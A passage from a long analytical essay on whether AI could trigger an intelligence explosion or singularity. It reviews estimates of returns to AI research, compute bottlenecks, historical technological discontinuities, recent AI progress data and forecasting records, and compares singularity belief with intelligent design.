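Most of the central estimates are above 1, but all but one of the ranges include values below 1. With the 2026 figures and the recent pace of 2.5-fold a year as the starting point, the equation gives about a fivefold rise in efficiency over the next five years if the return is 0.45. If the return is 1.07, the rise is about 240-fold, compared with 100-fold if the recent pace continued, and the formula reaches infinity after about 17 years. If the return is 2.52, it reaches infinity in less than two years.

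All of this assumes that AI can do the whole job. If people still had to do a tenth of the work and nothing could replace it, research would go only ten times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly. Tadepalli therefore adds a second condition, that the share of tasks needing people must shrink quickly enough.

To estimate how fast the work left to people shrinks, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks AI can complete. The lengths of METR's 96 test tasks suggest that each doubling of this limit automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work. The estimate counts only the growth in task length that comes from better software rather than more computing power, which is about 46 per cent of recent growth. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the 1 required, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

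Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the figure depends on how the ranges were chosen. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 per cent of the runs, which is a more robust result. Existing estimates also vary more for the growth rate of efficiency than for any other input.

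Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead how much AI is speeding up research now. They use Epoch AI's index of capabilities, on which doubling software efficiency corresponds to about 4.5 points. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have recently grown at about the same rate. For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or staff, a gain of 4.5 points would therefore have to double research effort, which is roughly 15 per cent per point.

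The index rose 16 points between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and its later Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that using Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even if it were right, productivity would have risen by only 9 per cent per point. Meeting the condition would have required about an elevenfold gain. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger, and an average over the whole period could hide a higher value at the end.

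They also explain how the condition could hold for a while and then fail. Suppose the low-level code on a lab's chips uses half of their capacity. AI might improve that code very quickly, but it could at most double its efficiency. A few such gains would produce a spurt of growth, which would end unless AI also became good at the harder parts of the research.

Experiments may be a tighter limit. A lab that suddenly had a hundred times as many researchers, but no more computers, might choose its experiments much better, or most of the researchers might wait their turn to use the computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which is closer to the truth by studying four labs between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If labs respond by shifting heavily towards computing,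 that suggests computing and researchers can replace each other.

The usual measure of how well researchers and computing can replace each other is the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, they can largely do so. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra computing. Whitfill and Wu's simpler model gave an estimate of 2.58. Their second model accounted for the fact that labs were training larger models, so a realistic experiment needed more computing, and its estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, though this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the second model is right, better software cannot produce an explosion on a fixed stock of chips unless ideas get easier to find as the software improves, in which case human researchers could have set one off without AI.

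The data are too limited to choose between the models. There are only 27 observations, one for each lab in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for computing used in research, so they assumed it was a third of the computing used in training, based on one press report about OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the error would not matter, but if the true ratio changed over time, both results could be wrong.

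Tadepalli's model leaves out this bottleneck, so its 49 per cent applies only if experiments do not hold the research back. But all three papers' main estimates also keep the stock of chips fixed, whereas better AI earns money, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this slower loop could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. The evidence so far does not settle whether e is positive for AI research. If it is, e could be anything from very small to large enough for a crisis within a few years.

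### What the infinity means

Suppose e is positive. In the example with k = 0.02 and e = 1, the first doubling takes 25 years. After twenty doublings the next takes twelve and a half minutes, and after forty it takes less than a thousandth of a second. Nobody can train a new AI system or make a chip in a thousandth of a second. The equation leaves out the time these steps take because it made no difference while doublings took years.

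If every doubling needs at least a day of training, the equation stops working when y is around 10,000, and from then on y doubles once a day. This growth is only exponential, but it would still multiply y by about a billion in a month. Since the equation predicts an infinite value, at least one of its assumptions must fail before the predicted date, but we can't infer from this which one will fail, or whether growth will then stop, level off or continue at a fixed but alarming rate.

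Physics has many equations in which a quantity becomes infinite in finite time. A coin spinning on a table, for example, wobbles faster and faster as it settles. In 2000 the mathematician Keith Moffatt published an idealised equation for this motion in which the rate of wobbling becomes infinite at a definite moment, which is about when a real coin stops.

Korotayev has also used the same fitted date to support opposite forecasts. In 2018 he took 2029 as a sign that progress would slow down. In *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity* (2025), Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev put the probability of artificial general intelligence by 2027–2029 close to one, partly because those years "surprisingly coincide" with the fitted dates. Their forecast may be right, but the coincidence is poor evidence for it, because the list of milestones behind the 2029 date ends in about 1995,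 with the Internet and the human genome, and contains no information about AI.

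## Breaks in technological trends, and the recent record of AI

Technological progress can outpace forecasts without becoming infinite. It could jump far above its past trend, or the trend itself could become much steeper and stay that way. People call both of these discontinuities, and often use the same word when a technology improves smoothly but its effects on society arrive all at once.

The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic produced a leap in the speed of communication. Until 1858 a message from New York to London went by ship and took more than a week. The cable then carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, as Grace reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). The printing press mostly changed the pace of growth in book production. In western Europe, production doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years after it, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous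 progress investigation* (2015), the study behind Grace's article. Telecommunications as a whole showed neither a leap nor a change of pace. Between 1840 and 2015 people could send more and more information over greater distances, but the improvement was never even ten years ahead of its trend. Yet the Internet, which depended on this steady improvement, reshaped news, commerce and politics within about two decades.

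Here, "discontinuity" means a one-time jump, and "change of slope" means a lasting change in the rate of progress. The two can look identical until later results arrive. Suppose a score rises by 10 a year, from 100 to 110 to 120, and then reaches 140. If the next two scores are 150 and 160, the score jumped once and then returned to its old pace. If they are 160 and 180, the slope has doubled.

A technology's social effects can change abruptly without a jump or a bend in the trend of its performance. If a job has 100 steps and a mistake in any one spoils the result, a machine that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will finish fewer than one job in a hundred correctly. At 99 per cent it will finish 37 in a hundred correctly, and at 99.9 per cent it will finish 90. An employer who needs nine good results out of ten will buy none of these machines for years while they steadily improve,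 and then buy many when they reach 99.9 per cent.

Something like this is happening in computer security. When developers publish a fix for a flaw, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw and exploit it before most users have installed the update. This weakness is old and well known, but exploiting it used to take a lot of time and expertise. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, used published fixes to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

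### Jumps that people saw coming

Smooth trends can produce a jump in one measurement. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further after 1903, but they could not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When Alcock and Brown flew across in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace calculates that the Wright brothers' first plane, which had a top speed of 30 miles an hour, would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it could have stayed in the air long enough.

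The same thing happened in 1957, with the first intercontinental missile. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at a ground speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest aeroplane on AI Impacts' list for 1945 flew at 288 knots, so the record had to jump as soon as rockets could fly that far. Grace points out that anyone who had noticed rockets improving faster than planes could have forecast this.

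Superconductors carry electric current without resistance when they are cold enough. Physicists understood their best theory to rule out this effect above about 30 kelvin, or 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1987 researchers surprised almost everyone by finding a ceramic that still worked above 90 kelvin.

Explosives became about four times as powerful for their weight over a thousand years, and the first atomic bombs were more than two thousand times as powerful for their weight as the best of them. Experts had disagreed about whether nuclear energy could be put to use. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, who had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs the year before, saw a report of the speech and soon worked out how a chain reaction could release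 the energy. He applied for a patent in 1934, although nobody yet knew of an element that would sustain one. Even after the discovery of fission in 1938, Niels Bohr thought a bomb impractical, because separating enough of the right kind of uranium would mean turning a whole country into a factory. He later told Edward Teller that the Americans had done this.

Bohr correctly judged what building the bomb would require, though he was wrong about the outcome. A contributor to the discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that physics alone does not explain the bomb's suddenness, since the Americans also had to scale up the production of uranium and plutonium. Grace puts the cost of the project at about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A spy who knew no physics might have guessed from the number of new factories that something large was coming.

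People can also predict a smooth trend without foreseeing its effects. In 1990, an engineer with a chart of transatlantic cable capacity could have made a decent estimate for 2010, since the curve stayed fairly smooth, but could not have foreseen social media from the chart. Evidence of discontinuity, which is a matter of a curve's shape, is therefore not evidence of unpredictability, which depends on what people can know beforehand, or vice versa.

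### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts collected past jumps in technology to judge whether AI is likely to make one. Its researchers looked for inventions that might have been sudden, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a bounty. They then chose a measurable feature of each invention and gathered historical data on it.

The study measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose the last measurement, five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new invention now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is a hundred years of progress at the old rate, and since five years have passed, the discontinuity is 95 years. The study ignores discontinuities under ten years and calls those over a hundred years large.

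Of the 38 trends they examined, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had a large one. In many cases the earlier data were so patchy that a jump didn't mean much. After setting those aside, the researchers were left with ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in about 2650 BC;
- the steamship *Great Eastern*;
- the telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866;
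- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic;
- the George Washington Bridge in New York;
- the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell the city in the First World War;
- nuclear weapons;
- the first intercontinental missile;
- the superconductor of 1987.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contain at least one of these jumps. The researchers went looking for jumps, so this share is not an estimate for technology in general, and they describe it as something like an upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* finds big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guesses that about a third of those would survive the closer scrutiny that AI Impacts applied. That would leave 4 in 50, or 8 per cent, which the author suspects is still too high.

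The size of a jump in years of progress depends heavily on the shape of the earlier trend. Between about 945 and 1945, the power of explosives relative to TNT rose from roughly 0.5 to 2, and nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500. If the earlier progress was exponential, power doubled every 500 years, and nuclear weapons added 11 doublings at once, or about 5,600 years of progress. If it was linear, they added three million years of progress. AI Impacts evidently assumed exponential progress in its own estimate of about 7,000 years, though few people would claim to know the shape of the trend for medieval gunpowder.

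The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship size had been growing linearly or exponentially, this was a jump of about 400 years' progress. But the biggest British warships had been growing more like a hyperbola that reaches infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Ships did not keep growing along the curve. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for four decades.

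Whether a technology shows a jump also depends on what is measured. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they made explosions cheaper. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high when the previous record was about one mile, perhaps because the Germans wanted to frighten Parisians and accepted a gun that was bad at most other things. Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of how well it did its job. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the six measures of overall performance had two jumps in total, neither of them large.

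This suggests a broad measure of AI's abilities should jump less than a score on one test. The two AI trends in the study were smooth. The image-recognition program AlexNet, whose win in 2012 persuaded many researchers to take neural networks seriously, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. In computer chess, the most striking result was four years ahead. But these are only two trends, and both ended before today's language models.

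Grace also noticed that jumps and changes of slope tend to occur together. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She offers this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a warning that faster progress may follow.

### Five points on Epoch's index

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, five points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is a little over four months of progress. AI Impacts' method subtracts the time between the two releases from that figure. If they were two months apart, for example, the discontinuity would be about two months.

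To reach AI Impacts' minimum of ten years, a model would have to beat the trend by 140 points. Cunningham and colleagues equate 4.5 points on this index with a doubling of software efficiency, so 140 points would be about 31 doublings, or a two-billion-fold gain. A technology that improves this fast is unlikely to show a ten-year jump on a measure designed for ships and pyramids. The superconductors show the same effect. The 1987 jump was worth 140 years because the record had been rising by only 0.41 degrees a year. At the later rate of 5.7 degrees a year, the same rise would count as ten years.

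For AI, even a sudden jump equal to one year's progress might be alarming. It would be 14 points, which on the same conversion is like suddenly making the software almost nine times as efficient. Fable scored above the earlier trend, but by far less than that. Bogaart and colleagues call the result "just one data point", and it may reflect a small jump, the start of a steeper trend or noise.

### Seven times faster

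The best recent evidence of a change of slope comes from pretraining, the earlier stage of development in which a language model learns to predict text before it learns to answer questions. Developers call the model's average error in predicting text the pretraining loss. A related quantity, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing between. In November OpenAI published this measure for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, tested on samples of its own code that it had kept out of training.

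Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity. The logarithm fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the logarithm is natural, perplexity itself had been falling by 2 per cent a year and is now falling by 14 per cent. After about 20 months at this rate, OpenAI would be ten years ahead of its former trend, without any single model having made a jump.

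The cause of the bend is in dispute. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the results of two years of ordinary human research then appeared in one model in about March 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also observes that pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. He reports another possibility, raised by the philosopher Toby Ord, that the shape of the graph comes from OpenAI's method of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

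If the catch-up explanation is right, the loss should go back to falling more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI is already finding the improvements, the loss should keep falling at the current rate or faster. Ten months of data are not enough to tell which is happening. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027.

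Pretraining loss also misses large gains from later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch's index. The 22-point difference came largely from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. OpenAI's models therefore improved greatly between 2023 and late 2025 while their pretraining loss barely changed.

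The slope of Epoch's index also increased, but earlier, roughly doubling around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) splits the index by company and finds that only OpenAI's progress sped up then. Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, also about twofold. No company has sped up twice, and the overall record has followed whichever company was improving faster.

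METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic, found that the company's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. It thinks AI's help with research is probably most of the reason the faster pace has lasted. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers this the most important news about AI risk in years. She estimates that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, since their work is only one of several inputs to progress, and warns that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. nostalgebraist suspects that the pace rose merely because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. OpenAI's progress sped up in much the same way in 2024, when AI agents were not good enough to have caused it.

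His explanation is simpler, but METR's researchers saw evidence he didn't have access to. The public version redacts most of what they found most informative, including their reasons for crediting AI. The shape of the bend is also uncertain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits quite well. METR had argued only against a jump with no change in slope.

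### How the forecasters did

Some forecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would progress. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and experts on AI had put it at 8.6 per cent.

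Extending the trend in a straight line would have worked better. Starting from GPT-5's 150 on Epoch's index in August 2025, a rise of 14 points a year would have put the record at about 168 by November 2026. Fable scored six points higher, so the forecast would have been about half a year behind. This forecast relies partly on hindsight, because the 14-point rate comes from data that include most of those fifteen months.

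Other forecasters predicted faster progress than occurred, at least for work outside the laboratory. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of how long a task AI can complete with the lengths OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's research. At an 80 per cent success rate, extrapolations from benchmarks gave lengths 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gave lengths 111 and 114 times those figures.

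A factor of 33 is only about five doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every three and a half months, which *METR Time Horizons* reports for benchmark tasks, the extrapolations were about a year and a half early and *AI 2027* about two years. Part of the gap exists because benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones, which is not a forecasting error. More seriously, Naam found that OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, AI will fall further behind the forecasts.

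Surveys of experts are harder to score because the dates they predict are often decades away. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart. For the full automation of labour, which sounds nearly the same, it moved from 2164 to 2116. Rewording a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. They also complain that too few of the field's forecasts have already come due.

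People almost completely failed to predict which abilities would come when. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark, made when OpenAI published its loss data, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 fit this pattern. Forecasters in 2025 who expected the general level of AI to keep rising were right, but few could have said that it would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis before it could reliably do an office job.

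### A surge and a gentle singularity

In Hanson's 1998 debate, the philosopher Max More accepted that machines would one day match human intelligence, but he expected a surge of progress rather than a singularity. He doubted that such machines would go straight on to superintelligence. Even very fast minds, he argued, would have to run experiments, wait for the results, get slower people to cooperate, and work through companies, laws and habits that change at their own pace.

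Electricity is a good precedent for him. In 1900, eighteen years after Edison opened his first power station in New York, electric motors drove only about 5 per cent of the machinery in American factories. Their share reached half in about 1920, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors.

The evidence on AI partly supports More. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. But the obstacles More describes are weaker inside AI companies. A laboratory that wants to use its own model for research needs no new factory and has few customers to persuade, so the surge could be well advanced there while most offices have hardly changed.

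Institutions can also slow a surge on purpose. Pachocki has proposed that laboratories agree on limits to pretraining loss and stay above each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but he sees drawbacks in using loss as the limit. As Lorica explains, companies would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, and they could use the wait to find better training methods. When the limit moved, the stored-up improvements might all arrive in one model, as gw thinks happened by accident at OpenAI. A rule meant to slow progress could then turn a smooth trend into a series of jumps.

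Sam Altman uses the word "singularity" for a transition he expects to be gradual. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that humanity had already passed the event horizon and that the takeoff had started, although daily life was still much the same. He expected people to get used to each marvel and soon demand the next. He described progress as a single smooth exponential, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. He forecast that 2026 would bring systems that could reach new insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that could do useful tasks in the real world. The first forecast has come true. In July 2026 he said that the world was now in the singularity, but he still saw one curve with no tipping point.

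The event horizon metaphor suits a gradual passage because the crossing can go unnoticed, but an event horizon is also a point of no return. If Altman means that nobody can now stop the development of superintelligence, he is making a claim about governments and companies, and a smooth curve is no evidence for it. He can hardly mean that the future is unknowable, because he has just said what would happen in 2026 and 2027. An exponential curve also has no special date, so "we are in it now" could have been said of the same curve ten years earlier. His claim therefore amounts to a forecast that AI will keep improving until it far exceeds people, and a judgement that the process is already too far along to count as the future. The forecast is bold, but it doesn't require a sudden jump in progress or a break in anyone's ability to predict.

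Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, would reserve the word "singularity" for a more severe break. His proposed tests include whether simple scaling models stop predicting AI's performance and whether change overwhelms labour markets, schools and courts within months, when they need years to adapt. He says history contains no true singularities by this standard, because institutions eventually absorbed every upheaval from the invention of writing to the Internet.

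His list includes the exchange of crops, animals, diseases and people that followed Columbus's voyages, which he says states and markets absorbed. European states did absorb it over generations, but the Aztec state fell in 1521, two years after Cortés landed.

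## The comparison with intelligent design

In May 2007, Mitch Kapor, a co-founder of the software company Lotus, called Kurzweil's theories "intelligent design for the IQ 140 people" in *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (O'Keefe, 2007), a Fortune magazine profile of Kurzweil. Kapor thought that a "religious impulse" lay behind the belief in a point after which everything would be unimaginably different. He said he would hold this view whatever numbers Kurzweil presented, though Kurzweil was very good at having "a lot of curves that point up to the right".

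He did not explain the comparison, and in 2007 he hardly needed to, because Americans had spent several years arguing over whether schools should teach intelligent design. A famous trial on the question had opened in September 2005, the same month *The Singularity Is Near* came out.

### What intelligent design claims

Supporters of intelligent design hold that a purposeful designer explains some features of living things better than undirected evolution does. They infer the designer from features they think evolution could not have produced. When they present the idea as science, they usually decline to say who the designer is, though most leading supporters are Christians who believe it is God.

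The biochemist Michael Behe argued in 1996 that some systems in cells are "irreducibly complex", meaning they stop working if you remove any one part. His everyday example was a mousetrap, which catches nothing without its spring. His best-known biological example is the flagellum, a rotating tail that bacteria use to swim. Natural selection keeps a part only if it is useful now, so Behe concluded that the flagellum could not have evolved by natural selection one part at a time.

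The mathematician William Dembski turned the inference to design into a procedure. An investigator first asks whether a law of nature made the event inevitable, then whether chance could plausibly have produced it. If neither explains the event, and it fits a pattern that one could have described without seeing it, the investigator concludes that somebody designed it. Dembski ruled out chance when the odds against such an event were worse than 10^150 to one, because he estimated that fewer than 10^150 elementary events could ever happen in the universe.

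Biologists object that natural selection keeps partial successes and builds on them, rather than relying on a single stroke of luck. If you toss 500 coins, the odds against all of them landing heads are about 3 × 10^150 to one, which is enough for Dembski to infer design. But if you keep the heads and toss only the tails again, you will have 500 heads after about ten rounds. Behe would answer that the flagellum's parts are useless until all of them are in place. But some of the parts can do a different job before the rest are added. Some of the flagellum's proteins closely resemble those of a tiny syringe that certain bacteria use to inject proteins into other cells.

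The trial arose because the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, had decided that biology pupils should hear about intelligent design as an alternative to Darwin's theory, and eleven parents sued. In December 2005 the federal judge, John E. Jones III, ruled for the parents and gave three reasons why intelligent design is not science: it allows supernatural causes; it treats any gap in the theory of evolution as evidence for design, as if no third explanation were possible; and scientists had refuted its attacks on evolution.

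Jones also found that the board had acted from religious motives, which mattered because the US Constitution bars public schools from promoting religion. But his three reasons don't depend on anyone's motives.

### Four charges in one remark

Kapor's comparison could mean any of these:

- Kurzweil assumes that history has a goal, as supporters of intelligent design assume a purpose in nature.
- People believe in the Singularity for religious reasons.
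- Kurzweil had his conclusion first and gathered numbers to support it.
- Nothing that happens could show the idea to be wrong.

Kapor said outright that the motive was religious, and his phrase "frantic arm-waving" came close to the charge about numbers. Other critics made the remaining two charges, that the singularity is treated as a goal and that events could not prove the prediction wrong. Kapor did say that Kurzweil thinks we are "heading to this point", but one can be heading somewhere without having a goal. He also evidently thought that events could prove Kurzweil wrong, because he had bet on it in 2002.

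### The six epochs

The evidence that Kurzweil sees a goal in history comes from his own book. *The Singularity Is Near* divides the history of the universe into six epochs, according to what holds and processes information:

1. Physics and chemistry: atoms and molecules.
2. Biology: DNA.
3. Brains: networks of nerve cells.
4. Technology: machines, and eventually computers.
5. The merger of human technology with human intelligence, which begins the Singularity.
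6. The universe wakes up: intelligence spreads out from Earth and rearranges matter and energy to compute as well as possible.

Each epoch uses the methods of the one before to create the next. Only the first four have happened, but the numbering makes the last two look like part of an established series. Kurzweil calls the sixth "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe". Elsewhere in the book he writes that evolution "moves inexorably toward our conception of God", though it never gets there. He reasons that evolution brings more intelligence, beauty, creativity and love, and people have described God as having all of these without limit.

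In *Appendix L*, an online supplement to his book *Our Grandchildren Redesigned*, the historian Michael Bess charges that Kurzweil's cosmos has a built-in goal. He thinks Kurzweil shares this idea with the philosopher Hegel and with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit and fossil hunter who believed that evolution was converging on an "Omega Point". All three see the cosmos as moving through orderly stages to a definite end, as an acorn grows into an oak. Bess finds the vision attractive but thinks the future is probably open-ended. The acorn comparison also suggests why the vision is so hard to support. We know what an acorn will become because we have seen others grow, but we have not seen any other universe go through Kurzweil's epochs.

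Zimmerman (2008) traces the theme further back, to the Christian doctrine of theosis, which holds that human beings can become God or like God. On his reading, Hegel and Kurzweil both think that God becomes fully real only through history, though Kurzweil gives the main role in this to our posthuman offspring.

Kurzweil comes closest to the subject of intelligent design when he discusses the laws of physics. He marvels at how exactly the constants of nature suit the growth of complexity, a fit that some defenders of design also cite as evidence. He remarks that some people see "a divine hand" in this, then offers other explanations. One is the anthropic principle, which holds that we could only be asking the question in a universe that allowed us to evolve. Another is that there are many universes with different laws, most of them barren, though he admits that it is hard to imagine how we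 could test this. He does not infer a designer. Intelligent design requires a great intelligence at the beginning, whereas in Kurzweil's account people and their machines create one at the end.

He also writes that the Singularity will amplify our destructive inclinations, so that "its full story has not yet been written". This is hard to reconcile with "inexorably" and "destiny". The passages leave little doubt that Kurzweil thinks the universe is heading toward a particular outcome. But his calculation for 2045 uses only the price of computing, the number of human brains and their computing power, so it does not depend on his claims about the sixth epoch.

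### A religious impulse

Like Kapor, the computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier compared the Singularity to religion. He called it "a new religion" and likened it to the coming of the Messiah, according to *When Humans & Machines Merge*, Kushner's (2009) Rolling Stone profile of Kurzweil.

Kurzweil spoke openly to Kushner about how much the subject means to him. His father, a composer, died of a heart attack in 1970 at the age of 58. Kurzweil has kept fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and papers, and hopes that future technology will let him bring his father back. At 61 he was taking 150 pills a day to live long enough to benefit from that technology himself. Krüger (2021), in *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, groups him with the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that computers in the far future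 would resurrect everyone who had ever lived.

Kurzweil's 2005 book also contains a partly playful conversation with Bill Gates, who tells him that his optimism is almost a religious faith. Kurzweil answers that "we need a new religion", because the old ones had to make sense of death when people could do little about it. Gates asks whether this religion has a God. Kurzweil says it doesn't yet, but will when the universe wakes up. *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, a review in Philosophy Now, quotes him as saying of the awakened universe, "That's about as close to God as I can imagine."

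Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, gave the comparison more structure in 2008 with the term "Apocalyptic AI". Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses divide the world into good and evil, describe believers who feel like strangers in it, and promise a new world where they will live in purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In these books, biology is the flawed old order, its limits make us unhappy, and we escape by moving our minds into machines. Kurzweil clearly fits the pattern. Vinge fits it less well, since he promised nobody salvation and thought the Singularity might end in human extinction.

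Lanier added that fanatics always expect the end of time in their own lifetime. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, his predicted date for the singularity, so the remark fits him only if he lives that long, which he takes pills to try to do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for such a bias in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no sign that people placed it just before their own expected deaths. More than a third of the predictions did put it 15 to 25 years ahead, which is suspicious because that is near enough to be exciting but far enough away that few people will check.

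According to O'Keefe, Kurzweil replies that his outlook is about mathematics and not religion. This is only a partial answer, because we can use mathematics to calculate where a curve will be in 2045 if it continues, but not to establish whether it will continue.

A better reply is that people's motives for accepting an argument do not show that it is wrong. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who preferred a universe without a beginning, suspected that the theory appealed to people because it resembled the Book of Genesis. He may have been right about some of them, but their motives had no bearing on the evidence. In 1965 astronomers reported faint radiation from every part of the sky, which the theory explained and Hoyle's did not.

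Motives matter when an argument depends on trusting somebody's judgement. Anyone can check the price of a computer without knowing how Kurzweil feels about his father. His medical forecasts depended much more on judgement, he had more to gain from them, and they turned out to be among his worst. Wishful thinking would explain this, but so would an honest mistake about how quickly biology can advance.

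### Numbers and faith

Kapor said the religious impulse was plain to him no matter what numbers Kurzweil produced. Taken literally, this makes Kapor as closed to evidence as he thought Kurzweil was. But his suspicion that Kurzweil reached his conclusion before he had the numbers deserves an answer.

Some of the evidence supports the comparison. Kurzweil had a lot of freedom in choosing his milestones, and he graded his own forecasts generously. When Kushner asked whether he could be wrong about the Singularity, he allowed that it might take a few years longer. "But I can't really imagine that I'm significantly off," he said. Stronger evidence is that he has kept the date of 2045 despite slower progress in computing and a smaller expected gain in intelligence. These changes push the date in opposite directions, but exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence.

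The computing curves, by contrast, are based on prices and speeds that other people can measure. The economist William Nordhaus, who was not arguing for the Singularity, published his own history of computing in 2007. He also found an improvement of more than a trillionfold since calculation by hand, though with a sharp break around the Second World War. Behe and Dembski have no comparable evidence and argue mainly from what they say evolution cannot do. Kurzweil starts from an improvement that has happened, though he may extend it too far.

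Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello made a related charge in their 2012 paper *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic*. A fideist believes on faith, without adequate reasons. They compared the Singularity with the miracles of Christianity, since both are momentous events that nobody now can see and that are far from us in time. They thought belief in such an event could be rational only if it rested on a sound argument from premises we have reason to accept or on enough observed evidence. In their view, believers in an intelligence explosion had neither, but they did not conclude that one would never happen.

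This was a fair criticism of anyone who was certain in 2012. Good had not shown that the improvements would not get smaller, and hardly anyone had measured how strongly improvements in AI speed up further ones. Some later estimates imply an explosion and others a slowdown. Someone who reads them can put the chance of an explosion at 30 or 60 per cent without relying on faith, but it still takes faith to be as certain as the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who told O'Keefe in 2007 that the Singularity was "completely obvious".

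### What would count against it

Intelligent design is hard to refute because its supporters say little about the designer. A being with unknown aims and unlimited means could have made any organism, so no organism is evidence against the idea. A forecast about a superintelligence whose goals are unknown is hard to refute for the same reason.

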